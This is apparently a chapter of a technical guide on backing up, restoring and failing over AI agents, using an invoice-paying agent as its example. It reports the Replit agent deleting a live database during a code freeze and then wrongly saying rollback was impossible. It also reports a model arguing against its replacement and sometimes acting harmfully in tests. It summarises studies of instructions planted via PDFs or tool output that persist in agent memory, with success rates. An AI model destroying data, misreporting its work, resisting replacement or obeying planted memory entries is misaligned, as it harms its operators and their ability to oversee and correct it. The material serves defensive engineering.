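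A copy that the agent's own credentials can delete therefore does not protect against the agent's mistakes, or against a thief who steals those credentials. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested through its programming interface, a change that *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a week after the incident. It also delays deletion of the backups. The delay would have spared Crane that weekend's trouble, but it helps only if somebody notices the deletion within two days.

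Write-once storage gives longer protection. It accepts new copies but blocks anyone from changing or deleting them until a set date. In its strictest form, it blocks even the account's administrator. For the invoice agent, a separate program could read the agent's data each night and write a copy to a write-once store under a second account, for which the agent would have no login. A mistake the agent makes today could then spoil tonight's copy but not last night's. However, the company can't remove anything from these copies before the set date, including personal data that someone has asked it to delete.

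### The Replit case

An agent may also be wrong about whether its mistake can be undone. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with the AI coding service Replit. Replit's agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. It then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

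The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew, in *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, that the agent had hallucinated and that it now searches the documentation before answering such questions. According to Fortune (2025), Replit also began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

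Lemkin recovered his data from a checkpoint, which worked because the system that held it was undamaged. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand unnecessarily. The people responsible for an agent need their own written recovery procedure, stored where they can reach it when the agent is down or mistaken.

### What to copy

Restoring the memory store alone doesn't restore the agent. To rebuild the invoice agent on a new machine, the company would need all of the following.

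| Part | What to keep | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The main prompt, standing rules and instruction files | The agent emails suppliers about bank details |
| Tool definitions | Each tool's description, code and limits | The payment tool no longer refuses unapproved payments |
| Harness | The exact version and its settings | The harness loads or summarises the same notes differently |
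| Model identifier | The exact model version and its settings | Nobody can tell whether odd behaviour comes from the data or the model |
| Memory text | Every entry, with its source and dates | Nobody can trace where a false entry came from |
| Search index | The index, or the name and version of the embedding model that built it | The agent has memories it can't find |
| Task records and logs | Open jobs, schedules, approvals and the effect log | The agent forgets a job or pays twice |

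The memory text matters more than the index, because software can rebuild an index from text but can't reliably do the reverse. The copies should form a consistent cut, except for the effect log, which should always be the newest available.

The table leaves out passwords, keys and access tokens. If a backup contains the bank login, anyone who can read the backup can get that login for as long as the copy exists. An old copy may also hold a key that the company has since replaced but forgotten to revoke. The backup should instead list which accounts the agent needs, what it may do in each, and who can issue a new key. After a restore, that person issues new keys and revokes the old ones. If the backup is encrypted, someone must store its decryption key separately, because the backup can't be read without it.

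### Why a faithful copy preserves errors

Backup software can check that a copy matches the original, but not that the original was correct. Nightly backups therefore preserve both outdated facts and entries that were never true, such as an account number that a faulty extractor misfiled.

Some false entries are deliberate. An attacker can put an instruction in a document or web page that the agent will read, and the agent may save it as an ordinary memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's PDF with a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure without the date and, on 13 July, sends a payment to an obsolete account.

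Chen and colleagues ran 310 simulated cases with 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. The planted content was in memory after the first task in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it caused the intended harm in a later task. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) found that such entries can remain inactive and then resurface in several later conversations. An agent that seems to be working normally may therefore already have planted content in its memory.

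Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how long a planted entry keeps influencing an agent. They added one malicious instruction to a tool's output, then had an agent on GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary tasks for up to 60 sessions, testing five memory systems in this way. With four of the systems, the agent followed the instruction less often as the sessions went by. With the fifth, Letta, it still followed the instruction in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta supplies a core set of memories in every session.

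The attack was weaker when the memory store already held about 50 ordinary conversations. In Letta, the instruction then had no effect on later tasks. The highest rate was in a system called Memora, where the instruction affected 5.3% of later tasks, but the agent still followed it at least once in 45% of runs.

The study counts sessions rather than days. If the invoice agent ran one session each working day, 30 sessions would take six weeks, and every backup from those weeks could contain the false entry.

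### How long to keep copies

Suppose the company copies the invoice agent's memory every night and keeps each copy for 14 days. A forged email plants a false account number in the memory on 1 September, and someone notices on 21 September. The oldest remaining copy is from 7 September, so every copy contains the false number.

To be sure of a clean copy, a company must keep copies for at least:

> time needed to notice the corruption + interval between copies

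If a company makes nightly copies and takes 20 days to notice corruption, it needs to keep each copy for 21 days, plus the time it takes to react. The 21st day is included because the last clean copy may be almost a day older than the corruption.

Railway's schedules, for example, keep daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies, made every 30 days, for 89 days. If corruption goes unnoticed for 20 days, all the clean daily copies are gone. The last clean weekly copy is between 20 and 27 days old, so it may expire on the day somebody needs it. The company should therefore stop old copies from expiring as soon as it suspects corruption, before it investigates. The monthly copies guarantee a clean version only if someone notices the corruption within 59 days.

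Even 89 days could be too short for the invoice agent. If a supplier invoices every quarter and an attacker plants a false number just after one invoice, the agent might not use that number until about 90 days later. Memory text takes up little space, so the company could keep monthly copies for a year or more and delete the larger workspace copies sooner.

### Restoring an old copy without losing newer entries

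Suppose the company did keep its copies for longer and has a clean one from 31 August. If it simply restores that copy, it also loses three weeks of valid entries, such as new suppliers and bank details that staff confirmed by phone. A safer repair keeps both versions and merges them:

1. Stop the agent and save the current memory store. It contains the false entry, but also the only record of what the agent learned in September.
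2. Restore the 31 August copy to a separate place that the agent can't use yet.
3. List every entry that the agent added, changed or deleted since then, with its source.
4. Put back the changes that came from reliable sources, such as the accounts staff. Leave out anything that came from the forged email or from entries based on it.
5. Ask a person to check the rest, including entries that mix true and false information.
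6. Rebuild the search index and any summaries from the repaired text.
7. Search the current payment log for payments to the false account.

Before step 2, the company should check that restoring won't delete newer backups. Railway's page on volume backups says they stay on the old volume, while its page on Postgres, a database program, says restoring removes them. Postgres users on Railway can also restore to any chosen moment, because the database continuously archives a log of its changes. This suits an accidental deletion at a known time, but it would discard every valid entry made after the restore point.

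Some experimental evidence supports sorting entries by source. *memorywire* (2026), which describes a tool for managing agents' memories, tested seven ways to clean a store that contained 30 planted entries. The score combined how well each method removed the planted entries, kept the valid ones and prevented the planted ones from returning. Doing nothing and wiping the store both scored 0. Removing everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1, while software that scanned the text for suspicious content scored 0.036. No automatic method that spared the valid entries could remove false instructions embedded in genuine facts from trusted sources, which is why step 5 needs a person. The test was small, and the tool's developers designed it.

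If nobody recorded the sources, the company can look for entries that seem to cause the bad behaviour. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks entries by their estimated effect on the agent's harmful actions and by how unusual their links to other entries are. In its tests, removing the suspicious entries made attacks succeed much less often. However, the method can start only after the agent has done something harmful.

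Asking the agent to clean its own memory is less reliable. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a general request to do this, the agents removed the planted content in 86.3% of cases, but they both removed it and kept all the valid entries the test required in only 56.1%. Results ranged from 21% to 93% across combinations of harness, memory system and model, and the researchers ran each case only once per combination.

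Deleting the original false entry may not be enough, because an agent that acts on it can write new entries that repeat it. In Yang and colleagues' tests with a basic attack, 18–40% of the sessions that retrieved the planted instruction retrieved a later copy of it, alone or with the original. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that summaries and search indexes can also bring deleted content back, so step 6 rebuilds them instead of restoring them.

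### Testing a restore

A restore test should start with only the backup, on a new machine and under a different account, so that it reveals anything the company forgot to copy. The company should also record how long the restore takes and how much recent work is missing, and compare these with its recovery time and recovery point objectives.

Files that open correctly are only the start. Todd Thiemann, the Omdia analyst, told ITPro that after an attack a company must also be able to show that the restored system is the right and safe version to run. For the invoice agent, the test could use a simulated bank and a set of old invoices with known answers:

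- an ordinary approved invoice, which the agent should pay once
- a duplicate, which it should hold
- an invoice with a changed account number, which it should refer to a person
- an invoice whose approval the manager has withdrawn, which it should not pay
- an invoice from a supplier added shortly before the backup, whose details it should find in memory

The company should run each case several times, because the model's answers may vary. Even 20 correct results out of 20 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%, which is far too high for payments. The tester should therefore also send an unapproved payment directly to the payment tool and confirm that the tool rejects it, regardless of the model's output.

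## Standby instances and automatic takeover

Rebuilding the invoice agent from a backup could take most of a day, during which it pays no suppliers. A standby, a second instance kept ready to take over, can cut the interruption to minutes or seconds. It also adds a danger, because the first instance may still be running when the standby starts paying suppliers.

### Cold, warm and hot standby

Engineers sort standbys by what is already running and how recent its state is, although they don't all use the category names the same way. The takeover times below are rough estimates for the invoice agent.

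| Kind | What is running | How recent its state is | Time to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Nothing, but the software and settings are ready to start | As old as the last backup or checkpoint | Minutes to hours |
| Warm | The harness, which does no work yet | Seconds or minutes old, from copies sent at intervals | About a minute |
| Hot | The harness, which receives every change as it happens | Current, or very nearly | Seconds |

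If the agent uses a commercial model, the provider already keeps that model running for all its customers. A new harness can start quickly, so most of the takeover delay comes from finding and loading the agent's state. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines also has to load the model, and it would need a second set of hardware for a hot standby.

An invoice agent that can be down for a day may need only a cold standby. Even a hot standby doesn't replace a backup, because it copies a false account number from the primary within seconds.

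### What happens in a takeover

Suppose instance A does the work, instance B is a warm standby, and a small monitoring program watches them both.

1. A's harness normally sends the monitor a short signal, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds. The heartbeats stop.
2. After three missed heartbeats, the monitor treats A as failed and selects B.
3. B loads the latest checkpoint and the effect log, and receives access to the bank and the mailbox.
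4. B looks up every payment marked "started" in the bank's records, then moves on to the next invoice.

A heartbeat shows that the harness is running, but the agent might have spent the last hour repeating the same search. If the harness sent a signal only after each finished step, a long model reply would look like a crash. The monitor therefore needs to track both the heartbeat and the time of the last finished step, and to allow a longer gap between steps than between heartbeats.

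The signals can also leave the cause unclear or point to the wrong one. Anthropic says that in the early version of its service, a bug in the harness, a lost network message and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open the container, which often held customers' data. During an incident on 2 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly rejected requests from Codex with a code that normally means the customer has sent too many. A harness that relied on that code would have slowed down and retried instead of switching to a standby.

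B may also lack things that only A had. *Agent Disaster Recovery*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, lists files on the first machine's disk, unsaved tool results, and a plan that existed only in the conversation. It also lists the provider's cache, a temporary store of recently processed text that speeds up replies. Losing the cache destroys no work, but B's first replies will be slower. If they exceed the harness's time limits, the harness may resend the requests.

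AWS and the blog post differ on how much of a takeover to automate. AWS's guidance page for developers, *AGENTREL03-BP02 Architect fault-tolerant memory stores with redundancy and failover*, lists manual takeover as a mistake because the agent stays down until an operator responds. The blog post recommends stopping the job and telling the user if the last action involved money or messages and its outcome is unclear. The invoice agent's company can do both. B can take over automatically, but if the bank's records don't show whether a payment went through, that payment should wait for a person.

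The AWS page also recommends that, if the memory store fails, the agent switch to a cache of frequently used entries until the store recovers. A cached entry may predate a correction, so the invoice agent could use the cache to match invoices to orders, but not to choose which account to pay.

### Keeping two instances in step

The classic way to keep a hot standby identical to the first instance is state machine replication. Leslie Lamport outlined the idea in a 1978 paper on the order of events in computer networks, and Fred Schneider set it out in full in a 1990 tutorial. Each copy of the program, called a replica, starts in the same state, receives the same commands and carries them out in the same order. If S is a replica's state, c is the next command and f is the program:

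> next state = f(S, c)

The program must be deterministic, meaning f always gives the same result for the same S and c. The replicas then stay identical without copying their states to each other. If replicas can only crash, a group of t + 1 can survive t failures. If they can also give wrong answers, the group needs 2t + 1 replicas so that the correct ones outvote the faulty ones.

Language models don't meet this condition, even with their randomness set to zero. Suppose both invoice agents receive invoice 224 for $4,000, which matches an order for $3,900. A emails the supplier to ask about the difference. B assumes it is a delivery charge and asks the manager for approval. The next day the supplier replies, "Yes, that's correct." Both agents receive the reply, but it answers a question that only A asked.

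If two instances had an independent 1% chance of differing on each decision, they would agree on all of their first 100 decisions only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Voting doesn't solve this, because two sound instances can choose different actions that are both acceptable.

The solution is to ask the model only once. A's harness already has to save each model reply before acting on it, so that A can recover from a crash. If it saves each tool result too, B can follow the same log without calling the model. B applies each recorded result, r, to its own copy of the state:

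> next state = f(S, c, r)

Now f is ordinary code again, and B stays in step with A. If A crashes before saving a reply, B asks the model again and may get a different decision. This is harmless because A never acts on a reply before saving it. However, B also copies A's mistakes. If A decides that a forged invoice is genuine, B will continue from that decision.

### When the first instance is only slow

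The monitor can't reliably determine whether A has failed or is merely slow. A crashed server, a frozen server and a broken network connection all produce silence, and however long the monitor waits, the next heartbeat could still be on its way. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take any length of time, no deterministic method can guarantee that a group of machines will reach agreement when even one may crash. Practical systems use a time limit, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Shortening the limit reduces downtime after a real crash but causes more false alarms.

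After a false alarm, A and B may both act as the invoice agent. A lease reduces this risk by giving one instance the right to act for a limited time. A separate lease service grants the lease, and the instance must keep renewing it. If A stops renewing its lease, the service waits for it to run out before granting one to B.

A lease alone isn't enough, because A can freeze between checking its lease and sending a payment. The lease service therefore gives each new lease a fencing number, one higher than the last. The instance attaches its number to every request, and the outside service rejects any request with a number lower than the highest it has received.

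1. At 14:00:00 A renews its lease, which has number 33, until 14:01:00.
2. At 14:00:50 A confirms that its lease is valid and marks invoice 225, for $900, as "started". Its server freezes before it sends the payment.
3. At 14:01:05, after A's lease has expired, B gets a lease with number 34.
4. B immediately registers number 34 with the payment service.
5. B searches for a payment on invoice 225 and finds none. The manager has just withdrawn her approval, so B puts the invoice on hold.
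6. At 14:01:30 A's server recovers and sends the payment with number 33. The payment service refuses it.

An idempotency key would not have stopped A's payment, because the bank had no earlier payment with that key.

The order of steps 4 and 5 matters because the payment service accepts number 33 until B registers its own number. If B searched first, A's payment could go through after the search but before the registration, and B would wrongly conclude that nobody had paid.

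A bank is unlikely to check fencing numbers, but the company can run a small payment gateway that does. The gateway holds the bank login, so neither instance can pay without going through it. Before it accepts number 34, the gateway must finish or cancel any payment it is already sending for number 33. A false alarm then causes little harm, so the company can set a shorter time limit. If the company has no gateway, it can cut off A's access to the bank or switch off A's server before B starts.

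The lease service can fail too, so engineers usually run it on three or five machines. State machine replication works well for the service because it is ordinary deterministic code.

### Keeping the session log outside the harness

In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, any new harness can take over from a failed one by reading the external session log, without a dedicated standby for each agent. According to Anthropic, the new harness needs only the session's identifier to do this, and it can also look up specific parts of the log, such as the events just before a particular action.

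This arrangement doesn't fit neatly into any of the usual three kinds of standby. Like a cold standby, it keeps no spare instance waiting, but like a hot standby, its saved state is current to the last event. It also uses fewer resources than keeping a second harness running for every agent.

A new harness can call the model without waiting for a container. Anthropic removed that wait to speed up ordinary sessions, and this cut the 95th percentile of time to first response by more than 90%. Replacement harnesses presumably benefit too.

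Even with the log, a slow harness could recover after its replacement has started, and both could then add events to the same session. Anthropic doesn't describe how its service prevents this, although a log could use fencing numbers to refuse events from the old harness. The log, harness and model all depend on Anthropic, so this design helps when a harness crashes but not when Anthropic has an outage.

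### How much a second instance helps

Suppose an instance is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If a second instance is down just as often but fails independently, both are down at once 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%. The pair is then available 99.99% of the time.

Now suppose a tenth of each instance's failures hit both at once. Each instance is down for 0.1% of the time from shared causes and 0.9% from its own:

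> both down = 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.108%

Availability falls to about 99.89%, and shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the remaining downtime.

| Instances | All failures independent | A tenth of failures hit every instance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% (88 hours down a year) | 99% (88 hours) |
| Two | 99.99% (53 minutes) | 99.89% (9.5 hours) |
| Three | 99.9999% (32 seconds) | 99.90% (8.8 hours) |

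When some failures affect all instances at once, adding a third instance prevents only about 42 minutes of downtime a year. Keeping two instances and halving the shared portion of failures from a tenth to a twentieth would prevent more than four hours.

These figures assume that every takeover is instant and successful. If one in 20 takeovers failed and left the agent down until A recovered, that would add nearly four hours of downtime a year.

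For two copies of the same agent, the shared portion may be much larger than a tenth. A damaged PDF that crashes A will probably crash B when B resumes the same invoice, and both may misread an ambiguous rule in the prompt. A second copy adds almost no protection against faults in the model, the prompt or the input.

Two instances that use the same provider share its outages, even if they run different models. On 4 March 2026, an internal scheduling system at OpenAI carried out a large batch of queued actions at once, which reduced capacity for several models for about 30 minutes. On 23 July, a network failure at one of OpenAI's suppliers disrupted traffic in one region. OpenAI reports that the supplier's automatic protection against attacks then caused a second wave of problems. A standby instance in another region might have helped in that case.

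Two days later, a faulty configuration update disrupted logins and other functions across ChatGPT, Codex and the developer API. OpenAI reversed the update after 51 minutes, but an automated system reapplied it about an hour and a half later, causing another 34 minutes of errors. Such incidents show that shared failures happen, but not what portion of all failures they make up.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

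Using a different provider for the standby should remove many of the shared causes of failure. But on the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) all had outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

| Company | Period (UTC) | Stated cause | Services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13:23–16:16 | An infrastructure issue | Several Claude models, on the website, the API and Claude Code |
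| xAI | 13:30–17:07 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre | Grok on the web, in apps, on X and through the API |
| OpenAI | 14:43–15:17, with further errors until as late as 16:55 | A routing error | ChatGPT and Codex |

The times come from the companies' status updates and statements, collected in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and two pages from the monitoring company Pulsetic, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). The end time for Grok follows from the outage length given in Ticong (2026), *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

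Ticong calculates that all three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. That figure counts OpenAI as down from the start of the routing error until Claude recovered. The routing error lasted only 34 minutes, so the true overlap is between 34 and 93 minutes.

The outage may have been less complete for companies whose agents use OpenAI's API than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's status page lists ChatGPT and Codex as affected, but not the API. *Claude models are temporarily unavailable due to a provider-side incident* (2026), a notice from the model reseller APIYI, described OpenAI's API as largely normal at 15:55 UTC, while Claude and Grok were still failing. A reseller's notice is weak evidence, and this one came after OpenAI had fixed the routing error. Duke University IT's *AI* (2026) described the problem more broadly, including any service that relies on OpenAI's models. Even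 so, an invoice agent that switched from Claude to OpenAI's API at 15:55 would probably have kept working.

Switching to another Claude model might not have worked. Pulsetic reported that Anthropic's list of affected models, which the company called exhaustive, included Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 but no models from its smaller Sonnet and Haiku lines. But APIYI reported that requests to all Claude models were failing or timing out.

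Nobody has shown that the three outages had a common cause. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners" also affected by the Memphis outage, so one computing centre can serve more than one company. CircleID notes that Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents at the time.

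If three providers were each down 1% of the time and failed independently, they would all be down together for an average of only 32 seconds a year. At that rate, 34 minutes of overlap would take about 65 years to accumulate. An overlap that long in one morning is a reason to doubt that providers fail independently, but it isn't proof, since the 1% is an assumption and one morning is weak evidence of long-run rates. Providers might also fail more often when demand peaks, which would make overlaps more common even if they shared no equipment.

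### A standby on another provider's model

Standby B can follow A's log even if it uses another provider's model, because applying a recorded decision doesn't require the model that made it. Once B takes over, it makes its own decisions, and its model may behave differently from A's.

Before that, the harness has to translate the log, because providers use different formats for conversations and tool calls. B's model may also have a smaller context window. If the memory store's search index depends on an embedding model from the failed provider, B can't search by meaning until the company builds a second index. The company also needs permission to send its suppliers' data to the second provider.

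Accounts and keys have to be ready in advance. During the September outages, Google reported a problem with newly created API keys for Gemini, its family of models, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. A company that waited until that morning to get a key might not have been able to use it. Access to several providers isn't enough on its own. Cursor uses models from several companies but still had problems that day, which it blamed on trouble at Grok and Claude.

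Ticong recommends temporarily removing the main model and checking that people can finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding the prompt or waiting for engineers. The tianpan.co post suggests a harsher test, killing the first instance during a tool call. The invoice agent's company could combine the two by blocking A's provider and shutting A down while A is sending a payment to a simulated bank. B passes if the bank receives exactly one payment, or if B stops and asks a person. AWS advises writing down the expected behaviour first and comparing it with the result each time.

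Returning to the first provider is another takeover and needs the same precautions. The provider's status page may show that service has resumed before customers can rely on it. OpenAI marked the incident as resolved more than an hour and a half before Duke OIT confirmed that OpenAI's services had recovered. OpenAI also warned that some Codex users might need to pair their mobile devices again. Once A can reach both its model and its tools, B should finish or hold its current payment and give up its lease. A then receives number 35, loads everything B recorded, and checks any payments still marked "started" before it pays anyone.

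## Replacing the model while keeping the agent's memory

When a company permanently replaces an agent's model, the new model inherits every note, rule and unfinished job, and may rely on them for months. A standby on another provider's model, by comparison, may run the agent for a few hours during an outage. The evidence on how well permanent replacement works comes mainly from two 2026 preprints, which tested open-weight models on invented tasks.

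### Why an agent changes models

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 61 days after it notified developers, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail with a "not found" error, so an invoice agent still set to Sonnet 4.5 would have stopped working. Anthropic plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. It gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models but may give only two weeks for previews, and it can give less notice for safety or legal reasons.

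Some providers redirect requests for a retired model to a newer one, so the agent receives no error. Google sends requests for its retired Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Databricks, a data platform that resells models, announced a similar redirection from 3.6 to 3.8. The invoice agent would keep running, but the company would be using a model it had not tested to choose which invoices to pay.

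Price is another reason to switch. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for the previous version, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A company may also switch because a newer model does the job better.

If a company has fine-tuned a model (trained it further on the company's own examples), what the model learned from those examples is in its weights and can't move with the memory store. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from. The company can keep the examples, but it needs a provider that will let it fine-tune another model on them. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning to new jobs on 6 January 2027.

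### Anthropic's promise to keep old weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all models that are publicly released or have significant internal use for at least as long as the company exists. When Anthropic retires a model, it interviews the model about its development and use and stores the answers in a report. It also records any preferences the model states about future models but does not promise to act on them.

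Replacing a model can be a loss to users who value it and to researchers and, most speculatively, may go against the model's own interests. It can also create a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and when it had no acceptable way to prevent this, it sometimes took harmful actions.

The promise offers little to the invoice agent's company, which can't obtain the weights or keep sending requests to the old model. Anthropic has set no date for bringing retired models back, and it says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit Anthropic to doing the same for other models.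 OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. A company can be certain of keeping a model only if it runs an open-weight one itself.

### How well a new model reads old memory

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested what happens when one model reads memory that another wrote. The study used 48 synthetic histories, each with 160 questions on topics such as current facts, changes over time and contradictions. The answers were random codes that no model could know from training and that software could score exactly. The two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, were both small.

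The researchers stored each history in four formats:

- the full transcript, which the model reads from start to finish
- chunks of the transcript, from which an embedding search picks the eight closest to the question
- notes, in which a model summarises the history in its own words
- fixed fields, in which a model fills in set slots, such as the deadline of project A

No model writes the first two formats, so changing the model that does the writing affects only notes and fixed fields. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

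| Format | Model reading | With memory it wrote itself | With memory the other model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed fields | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed fields | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

If a company replaces Llama with Qwen but keeps Llama's notes, the agent's accuracy falls from 37.6% to 33.9%, even though Qwen does better than Llama on every format in this test and scores 47.2% with its own notes. Llama, by contrast, does better with Qwen's notes than with its own.

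Goyal and Ray predicted that notes would lose more than five percentage points on average across the two directions, but the gain in one direction cancelled the loss in the other. The difference between directions seems to come from how much each model writes down. In a trial run with a larger space limit, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and Llama's kept 64.5%.

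Fixed fields survived the change almost perfectly, but the researchers had designed them around the events in the test. A real agent will encounter facts that don't fit any existing field. The invoice agent could store account numbers and due dates in fixed fields, but it would still need a sentence to record its suspicion about invoice 217.

### Why old and new vectors do not mix

A change of embedding model can damage memory even if the model that reads the results stays the same. The search turns each question into an embedding, also called a vector, and looks for stored vectors that point in a similar direction. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a stored vector d:

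> similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A vector's numbers have no meaning outside the embedding model that produced them. Suppose an old model represents texts about bank accounts as (1, 0) and texts about deliveries as (0, 1), while a new model does the reverse. Each model works well alone. But if a company embeds a question about a bank account with the new model and searches the old vectors, the question becomes (0, 1) and has a similarity of 1 with the texts about deliveries.

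Real vectors are much longer. If the two models produce vectors of different lengths, the database normally reports an error, but if the lengths match, the search returns the wrong entries without warning.

Goyal and Ray tested this by upgrading an embedding model, bge-large-en, from version 1.0 to 1.5. Both versions produce 1,024 numbers per text.

| Index | Searches that found the evidence | Questions answered correctly |
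|---|---|---|
| All old vectors | 48.5% | 42.6% |
| Half old, half new | 52.1% | 47.5% |
| All new vectors | 60.0% | 54.5% |

The half-converted index lost nearly 60% of the gain from the upgrade. The old and new vectors came from two versions of the same model and were still fairly similar (a cosine of 0.904), so mixing vectors from unrelated models would probably do more damage.

Providers retire embedding models as well. AI Tools History Archive lists Google's text-embedding-004 as shut down on 14 January 2026. After a shutdown, a company can't embed new questions with the old model, so it can no longer search the old index by meaning. Re-embedding everything with a new model is cheap if the text still exists. In Goyal and Ray's tests, it cost about $0.013 per history and always restored full performance.

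### Writing, searching or reading

When an agent gives a wrong answer after a change of model, the new model is the obvious suspect. To find out where the information was lost, Goyal and Ray asked the same questions in three ways. They let the agent search its memory normally, then handed it the stored entries that contained the answer, and finally gave it the original event. The differences in accuracy show how much each stage loses:

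> lost in searching = accuracy with the right entries − normal accuracy
>
> lost in writing = accuracy with the original event − accuracy with the right entries
>
> lost in reading = 100% − accuracy with the original event

| Format | Normal accuracy | With the right entries | With the original event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 41.6% | 45.2% | 91.9% |
| Transcript chunks | 55.0% | 91.4% | 91.9% |

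With notes, about 80% of the total loss occurred during writing, because the answer was missing from the notes or unusable. With chunks, 81% occurred during searching. Reading accounted for only 8 percentage points in either format, so replacing the new model with one that reads better would have recovered little.

Missing information also explains why rewriting old notes failed as a repair. The researchers counted a repair as successful if the new model reached 90% of the accuracy it would get with its own notes. Rewriting from the old notes alone met this standard for none of the 48 histories, whether Llama replaced Qwen or Qwen replaced Llama. Llama could already use Qwen's notes better than its own before rewriting them, so a company should check whether inherited notes need repair before it rewrites them. In a separate test, Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites, which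 would be a serious fault in a store of account numbers.

When the new model had access to the original history, Qwen succeeded for 34 of the 48, at a median cost of $0.76. Llama succeeded for none, because it reached its output limit before finishing. The original text is therefore necessary for repairing notes, but the model repairing them must also be able to finish within its output limit.

The study covers one pair of small, older models and a simple search that doesn't rerank its results, so the exact losses will differ for a commercial agent. The finding about rewriting should still carry over, since no model can recover a fact from notes that omit it.

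### The same stored state, different decisions

An agent might keep all its memories after a change of model and still make different decisions. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow rules equally well after such a change. They gave three open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same stored state. The state described an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable and included three memories of resisting pressure, such as refusing a manager who wanted to skip a verification step.

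In each run, the researchers first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a workplace scenario with several options, only some of which followed the rules. After it chose, they pushed back and recorded its final choice. The 96 test items came from 12 regulated domains. Each model ran every item five times under four conditions, for 5,760 runs in total. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the answers.

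In every run, the judge rated the agent's stated commitment to the rules as strong or absolute. But the agent's final choice broke the rules in 2.9% of runs with Gemma, 5.5% with DeepSeek and 6.2% with GLM. A company that moved its agent from Gemma to GLM would therefore see about twice as many violations under pressure, and asking the agent about its principles would not reveal the increase.

| Change of model | Difference in compliance | 95% confidence interval |
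|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 |

Running the same model again in a new session changed compliance by less than a point, a difference that could be due to chance.

The stored state itself helped only Gemma, raising its compliance by 5.8 points, from the lowest of the three models to the highest. The effect was −0.2 points for GLM and +1.2 for DeepSeek, either of which could be chance. These two may have had little left to gain, because all the agents had the rules of their task with or without the stored state. Kang and colleagues then added a message telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its identity and values had not. The message made no measurable difference to any model.

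The difference between Gemma and DeepSeek is weak evidence because its interval barely excludes zero and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The 96 items are also variations on only 12 scenarios, one per domain, and the judging model may have scored some models more generously than others. Unlike the invoice agent's memory, the stored state did not build up through an agent's own work.

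GLM and DeepSeek break the rules at similar rates, about 6%, but they may do so in different cases. Suppose the old invoice agent was too lenient about late approvals and the new one is too lenient about changed account numbers. Their totals may match, but a manager who has learned to watch for late approvals could miss the changed account numbers.

### Workarounds built for the old model

The harness can also be out of date. For example, Anthropic built context resets to stop Sonnet 4.5 from rushing, but they were "dead weight" with Opus 4.5. Anthropic concludes that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, which go out of date as models improve.

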